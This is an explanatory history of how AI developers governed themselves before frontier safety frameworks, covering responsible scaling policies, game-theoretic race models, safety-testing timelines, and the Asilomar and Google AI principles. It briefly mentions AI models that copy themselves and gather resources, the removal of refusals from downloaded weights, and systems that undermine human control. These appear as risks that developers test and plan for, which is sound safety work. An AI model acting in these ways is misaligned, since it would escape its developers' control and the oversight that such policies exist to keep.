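# How AI Developers Governed Themselves Before Frontier Safety Frameworks

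## What is a frontier safety framework, and what came before it?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what it will do if it finds them. The first one appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published theirs by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

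Developers had been governing themselves for years before that with other tools, almost none of which the law required. They signed statements of principle, held some models back and released others in stages, argued over which research was too risky to publish, documented what their models could not do, and set up internal committees to review products. Near the end of the period, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities.

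### Models, weights and access

Most of this history concerns language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. One example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further training.

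What a model learns sits in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts bit by bit until the predictions improve. In everyday use "weights" means the same thing. (Strictly, the weights are those parameters that set how strongly one node of the network acts on another.) The count of parameters is what people usually mean by a model's size, and size mattered because larger models, trained on more text with more computing power, got better in a fairly regular way. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve

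$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the computing power that goes into training, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts), and $c$ is the error that no amount of computing removes. The company fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to much smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve gave GPT-4's final loss accurately. It kept the model's actual size secret, and cited both competition and safety as reasons.

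Predicting a model's loss, however, is not the same as predicting its abilities. OpenAI also managed to forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, but it found other abilities hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that its next model would be better without knowing what new abilities it would have, which is a large part of the case for testing models for dangerous abilities.

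Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. A developer can release an "open-weight" model by putting the weights online for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, although most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The developer can instead keep the weights and let people use the model through an application programming interface (API), which runs through the developer's own servers. With API access, the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user or change the model. After an open release, it can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded, and it cannot recall them. Theft puts weights beyond the developer's control in the same way, which is why later frameworks devote so much space to securing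 them.

Another term that comes up often is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which nobody had built when the early documents appeared. Definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that matches or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, regardless of their economic value. A promise that depends on AGI being close is therefore only as clear as the definition it uses, and somebody has to judge when that condition is met.

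The other term, voluntary commitment, means a promise that no law requires the developer to make. The best-known set dates from July 2023, when the White House announced promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the promises included sharing information on safety practices and developing watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content. One study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites in its second update, found that companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

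### The five parts of a framework

The founding definition comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a short text dated 26 September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. It defined a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. "Scaling" here includes bigger training runs as well as better tools, prompts and fine-tuning, since all of these can increase what a model is able to do.

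ARC Evals thought a good policy should have five parts. The first was limits, the specific observations about a model's abilities that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue. Later frameworks usually call these capability thresholds. One of ARC Evals' two examples was a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed for a weapon. The other was a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles it meets in the wild. ARC Evals called this autonomous replication and adaptation.

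Protections are the measures that keep a model safe to hold and use. In the bioweapons case, ARC Evals wanted developers to prevent users, including their own staff, from getting the model's help with such weapons, and to secure the weights well enough that no malicious actor could steal them. Security matters even if the developer never releases the model, because a stolen copy comes without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions.

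Evaluation means the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly. The developer has to decide which tests to run and how often. Response is what the developer does if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly. ARC Evals asked whether the developer was prepared to pause further gains in ability until the protections caught up. It thought the pause might have to be indefinite for some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction.

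The last part is accountability. Employees, outside critics and others with a stake need a way to check whether the developer is keeping its promises, and the developer should not be able to change the policy hastily or in secret. Revisions are common, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

A hypothetical company, Halden, illustrates how the parts are meant to work together. Halden is training a new language model. Its policy sets one limit, which a model reaches if it can guide a person with basic laboratory training through making a biological weapon. To test for this, biologists grade the model's help on 50 harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. A score of 40 counts as reaching the limit. Halden treats 30 as a warning, because a test can easily miss some of what a model can do. Before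 releasing a model that has reached the limit, Halden must show that its safeguards against misuse hold and that the model's weights are secure.

Halfway through training, the model scores 32. Nothing has to stop yet, but Halden brings forward its security work. The finished model scores 43, so the company tests both its safeguards and its security. Hired testers spend three weeks trying to get weapons advice past the safeguards and fail, but the security reviewers break into the server that holds the weights. As the policy requires, Halden withholds the model, moves the weights to an isolated system and does not start on a stronger model. Its board and an outside auditor receive the scores and the review, so the chief executive cannot quietly waive the result, and the company publishes a summary. Four months later, a second review shows that the vulnerability is fixed, and Halden releases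 the model with monitoring in place.

If the safeguards had failed instead, ARC Evals would have had Halden withhold the model even from its own employees. In either case, what matters most is that Halden set the scores and their consequences before it had a finished product to sell.

Real frameworks are rarely this neat, for reasons ARC Evals acknowledged. The science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and nobody could be sure of finding measures that would catch early signs of them without constant false alarms. Competition was another problem, because the policies might even add to the risk if careful companies paused and careless ones did not. ARC Evals therefore suggested an escape clause. A developer might continue scaling if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, but it would have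 to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A month after publication, ARC Evals responded to readers' worries by revising the text to make clear that it did not see these policies as a substitute for regulation.

The frameworks that companies later wrote differ most in their most demanding commitments. By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve included some safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development.

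The same five parts can be used to compare earlier practices, such as a set of principles, a delayed release or a document on a model's limits. For each practice, we can ask whether the developer named in advance a result that would change its plans, what protections it had, and how it tested whether they were enough. We can also ask whether the developer was bound to do anything if they were not, and whether anyone outside could check.

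### The organisations

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which was controlled by the nonprofit's board and capped investors' returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit business and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. The two companies designed a supercomputer together for OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*.

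DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that several large technology companies set up in 2016 to work out good practice with academics and civil society groups.

ARC Evals started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. *ARC Evals new report* states that, by the time of its first public report, the team had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems. On 4 December 2023, it became an independent organisation and took the name METR.

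### Why GPT-4 belongs to the earlier period

OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first versions of Claude on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). ARC Evals published its proposal for responsible scaling policies six months later.

Most of the GPT-4 work relevant to this history happened even earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks and safeguards, training finished in August 2022. That month OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe the model for harmful behaviour. One group, ARC, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

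GPT-4 had protections and went through the kind of evaluation that frameworks later made routine. But no developer had yet published a framework, and OpenAI had no public policy stating which test result would have kept the model from release.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2023

- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, publishes an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.
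- December 2015: A group including Sam Altman and Elon Musk announces OpenAI.
- September 2016: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- January 2017: Researchers and company leaders meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on 23 AI principles.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles.
- October 2018: Margaret Mitchell and colleagues propose model cards, short documents on a model's uses, test results and limits.
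- February 2019: OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and withholds the largest version.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
- April 2020: Miles Brundage and colleagues propose ways to make developers' claims about their systems checkable.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens its API, with GPT-3 behind it.
- May 2021: The Partnership on AI publishes recommendations on responsible publication of research.
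- April 2022: OpenAI presents the image generator DALL-E 2 and gives access to a small group.
- May 2022: Google describes its image generator Imagen and does not release it.
- June 2022: Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish joint best practices for deploying language models.
- August 2022: Stability AI releases the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion; OpenAI finishes training GPT-4.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
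- February 2023: OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on its approach to more powerful systems.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 17 March 2023: ARC publishes its own account of testing GPT-4 and Claude, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
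- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy.
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals publishes its description of responsible scaling policies and their five parts.

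## Why were developers expected to compete at the expense of safety?

In 2023, ARC Evals worried that careful companies might pause while careless ones pressed ahead. This drew on an older argument that developers may compete at the expense of safety even if none of them is reckless, as long as finishing first brings a large reward and safety work slows them down. A 2013 paper set out the argument in a mathematical model, and a 2019 paper by three OpenAI researchers developed it through an analysis of companies' incentives.

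### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and a journal version followed in 2016. The paper models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

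A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both of which know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by going below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is therefore worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

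$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta/e$ is 1 or more. To avoid unnecessary risk, it takes as many precautions as it can without losing the lead.

For example, if the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5 and the enmity is 0.6, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, or 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This leaves an even chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, the follower could win with just under 0.4. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.28, so the follower would overtake.

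If the follower's capability rises to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to about 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%, even though the leader's capability is unchanged. If the gap stays at its original size and enmity is halved to 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, for three levels of information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$, meaning that the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

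| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and more teams usually raise it. (The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.)

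More surprisingly, risk in the model is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team without this knowledge has to choose one safety level for every possible situation. A small cut in safety would rarely change who wins, but it would make every win more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that sees a rival close behind, can tell when reducing safety is likely to be worth the risk. Public knowledge isn't always the worst case, though. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 42% when everyone's capability is public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

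Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams and building trust between them would help. They noticed a difficulty with their result on information, since keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build.

### Why ordinary incentives might fall short

Companies in most industries have reasons to make their products safe even when they compete. Customers prefer safe products, courts award damages for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that all of these incentives looked weaker for AI.

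Customers can't inspect a complex neural network any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, so they can't easily pay more for a safer one. The developer may not know how safe its system is either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a court's biased software rates as dangerous. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. Very little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019. Writing it would take detailed technical knowledge, and companies could move to another country to avoid it.

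Competition makes matters worse because a rival can get ahead while a developer is testing. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from getting to market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure had already raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

They called the result a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful. An example with invented payoffs illustrates this. Each cell lists company A's payoff first and company B's second.

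| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability $p$. Being careful is worth $3p$ to A, and cutting corners is worth $4p + (1 - p) = 3p + 1$. Cutting corners is better by 1 whatever A believes about B. The same is true for B, so both companies cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

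Now suppose customers leave a company if it is the only one cutting corners, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. Cutting corners is now worth $p + 1$ to A, and A does better by being careful if $p$ is above one half. If the payoff for being the only careful company also rises from 0 to 0.5, A does better by being careful if $p$, the chance that B will be careful, is above one third.

Askell and colleagues named five factors in cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in this example. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so (a higher $p$), if both gain more from being careful (the 3), if it loses less by being careful alone (the 0), if it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and if things go worse for everyone when nobody is careful (the 1). They cited the OpenAI Charter's assist clause as one step a company might take against racing. Under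 that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and help it instead.

The paper proposed four strategies. Developers and others could correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Companies could work together on shared research problems, including safety, within antitrust law. They could open more of their work to outside oversight. And governments, funders, customers and the industry itself could reward high standards or penalise low ones, for example by giving careful developers early access to new computing hardware.

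It is doubtful that an industry can do this on its own. Askell and colleagues compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that observers generally consider less successful. They suggested that the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. None of the voluntary practices that preceded frontier safety frameworks had that kind of backing.

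### Objections to the race argument

The most obvious objection to the 2013 model, in which each unit of safety takes a unit off a team's score, is that safety can also increase sales. A business may well pay more for a model that doesn't insult its customers or help criminals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit, but the supplier could invest too little because it didn't receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, so the objection is weaker for them than for the firms that use their models. Customers are also more likely to notice an offensive answer than a missing safeguard against a rare catastrophe.

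The assumption that there is a single winner is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also wait so that rivals do the risky experimenting for them.

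Without a finish line, the pressure to compete may continue from one release to the next, which Askell and colleagues called a perpetual race. The amount of money involved suggests that it will. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To profit from that spending, the leading developers have to keep outpacing each other and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

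A more basic criticism is that the models take the competitors' motives as given. Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, but they didn't believe this and warned that treating companies that way could make it true. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. In the payoff example, such talk lowers $p$, so a company that keeps hearing that its rivals will cut corners may stop being careful even if no rival has changed its behaviour.

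This criticism is now common in discussions of competition between countries. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States and China are not in a race, and that such a race wouldn't be worth running. A collection of essays from the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) argues directly that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, and that this effect matters more than whether the description is accurate.

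A little experimental evidence shows how people respond to a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

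The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to push people towards unsafe choices, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These findings were exploratory and came from a simple game whose players weren't running AI companies, but they fit the idea that a developer's beliefs about its rivals can matter as much as its beliefs about how dangerous the technology is.

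### Later models

Economists later built more realistic models of the problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model also shows rivals slowing down when one firm credibly commits to doing so, which offers some hope for voluntary promises.

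*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research at all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only partially and much of the benefit is lost.

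Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact numbers. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

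*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects of the other.

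Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, which seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so knowledge can only help them decide when to gamble, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting. Real developers release one model after another and watch each other closely, so the later result is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose what their models can do.

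### Has competition shortened safety testing?

By 2026 developers were describing their situation in much the same terms. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on joint action and, to some extent, regulation. We would expect this in a collective action problem, although a company that simply didn't want to slow down might say the same.

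Testing times give a more direct measure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days for safety tests, where it had once allowed months (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

Published records confirm that outside testers often get little time. miclchen compiled the disclosed testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its results. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but it spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 that summer. In early 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's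 Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

A decline is harder to show from these records. OpenAI recruited GPT-4's outside testers well before launch but didn't say how long each had access, and many later developers didn't disclose testing periods at all.

The testing periods are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they may underestimate what a model can do.

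Competition is a plausible cause of short testing periods, but there are others. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), testers said they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks, as companies hurried models to market. They also described rising computing costs and limits on how often they could query a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing periods to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers would therefore have little power to ask for more time even if a developer had no close rival.

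## What did the AI principles and open letters of 2015 to 2019 achieve?

Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that a developer has more reason to be careful if it expects its rivals to be careful. By then, researchers and companies had been signing public statements about how people should build and use AI for four years. Nobody could enforce these statements, and signing most of them required no sacrifice. Google's 2018 list of applications it would not pursue was more demanding, but the company deleted it after nearly seven years.

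### The letter of January 2015

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The open letter that followed recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and a longer accompanying document suggested projects in computer security, economics, law and other fields. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose founders all signed the letter, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among the signatories the three founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who helped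 found OpenAI later that year.

People from rival companies could agree on this letter because it asked for research and didn't commit anyone to test, delay or disclose anything. Its clearest result was research funding. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January for grants that the institute would administer. The letter may also have made the subject more respectable, though that is much harder to measure. The president of the main American AI society signed it alongside Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

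### The Asilomar principles

Two years later the institute tried to find out whether the field could agree on something more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. The organisers condensed proposals from existing reports into a draft list, then revised it heavily after surveying the people they had invited. At the conference, small groups criticised the draft in detail and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version, and kept only those that at least 90% supported. This left 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues.

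A threshold of 90% is good evidence that the participants agreed, although an institute worried about AI risk had chosen them. It also favours wording that people with different views can interpret differently. The principle on race avoidance is an example: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Two companies that deeply distrust each other could both support this. The principle leaves open which standards they should keep, how one team would find out that another had cut corners, and what it should do then. In the payoff example from the previous section, the principle describes the outcome in which both companies are careful but gives neither a reason to expect it.

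The principle on capability caution holds that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus on them. Two of its signatories drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He worried more about job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

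One of the 23 Asilomar principles covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved version then does the same. Under this principle, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or numbers "must be subject to strict safety and control measures." Most of the other principles use "should". This one also ties a requirement to a particular kind of system, which makes it the nearest of the 23 to a capability threshold. But nobody specified the measures or who would decide when a system needed them.

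The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories, and gives a later running total of 5,720. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research. A resolution introduced in the California legislature in 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, quotes all of the principles. It would be difficult to name a decision that any AI developer made differently because of the principles, and they are worded so generally that it would also be difficult to show that a developer had broken one.

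### The pledge on autonomous weapons

The institute's work on weapons led to a more definite promise. In July 2015 it helped to organise an open letter on autonomous weapons, addressed mainly to governments. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers signed it, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Three years later, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), in which the signatories themselves promised not to take part in or "support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

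*About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the time it was announced on 18 July 2018. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual. Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, among the signatories. The institute said the pledge covered weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

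This promise covered a named and defined activity, so it was at least possible to break. But it was unclear what counted as "support". A company that builds a targeting system for an autonomous drone plainly supports such weapons, but one that sells a general-purpose model to an army, and lets the army decide how to use it, could argue that it doesn't. In 2018 few people needed to settle the question, because most of the AI that armies wanted was built for a particular job.

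### Google's list, 2018 to 2025

One such job was Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. The final number was above 4,000, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens of employees resigned, while Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that several did. Management resisted at first. About a week before publishing its principles, Google said that it would not renew the contract, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

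Pichai published the principles on 7 June 2018. The seven objectives resemble those of many other companies: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The document differed from others in also listing four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy. Pichai also wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

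The list was less strict than it looked, and Google itself would judge every case. The first item, on technologies likely to cause overall harm, allowed Google to proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The item on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. This might not have ruled out Maven, whose software analysed video while people decided whether to strike. The item on surveillance depended on "internationally accepted norms", which Google didn't identify.

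Even so, the list affected what the company did. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much the principles mattered, but a company that wanted only good publicity is unlikely to have cited them as a reason to turn down business.

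On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three "core tenets" of bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress, and dropped the list of excluded applications. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, doesn't mention the removal. Google's stated reasons for the update were that AI had turned from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, which Google believed democracies should win.

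| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | What the 2025 announcement has instead |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | The same weighing of benefits and risks, now for all work |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
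| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

The exception in the first item of Google's old list thus became the general rule. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that the new language was vague. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch accused the company of backtracking. AFP noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

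The same post announced a new version of Google's frontier safety framework, with additions on securing models against theft, preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google expanded these rules on model capabilities the same day it dropped its rules on how customers could use its models. A frontier safety framework does not replace the old list, because a model can be well below every capability threshold and still be useful for surveillance or choosing targets.

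### Other companies' principles

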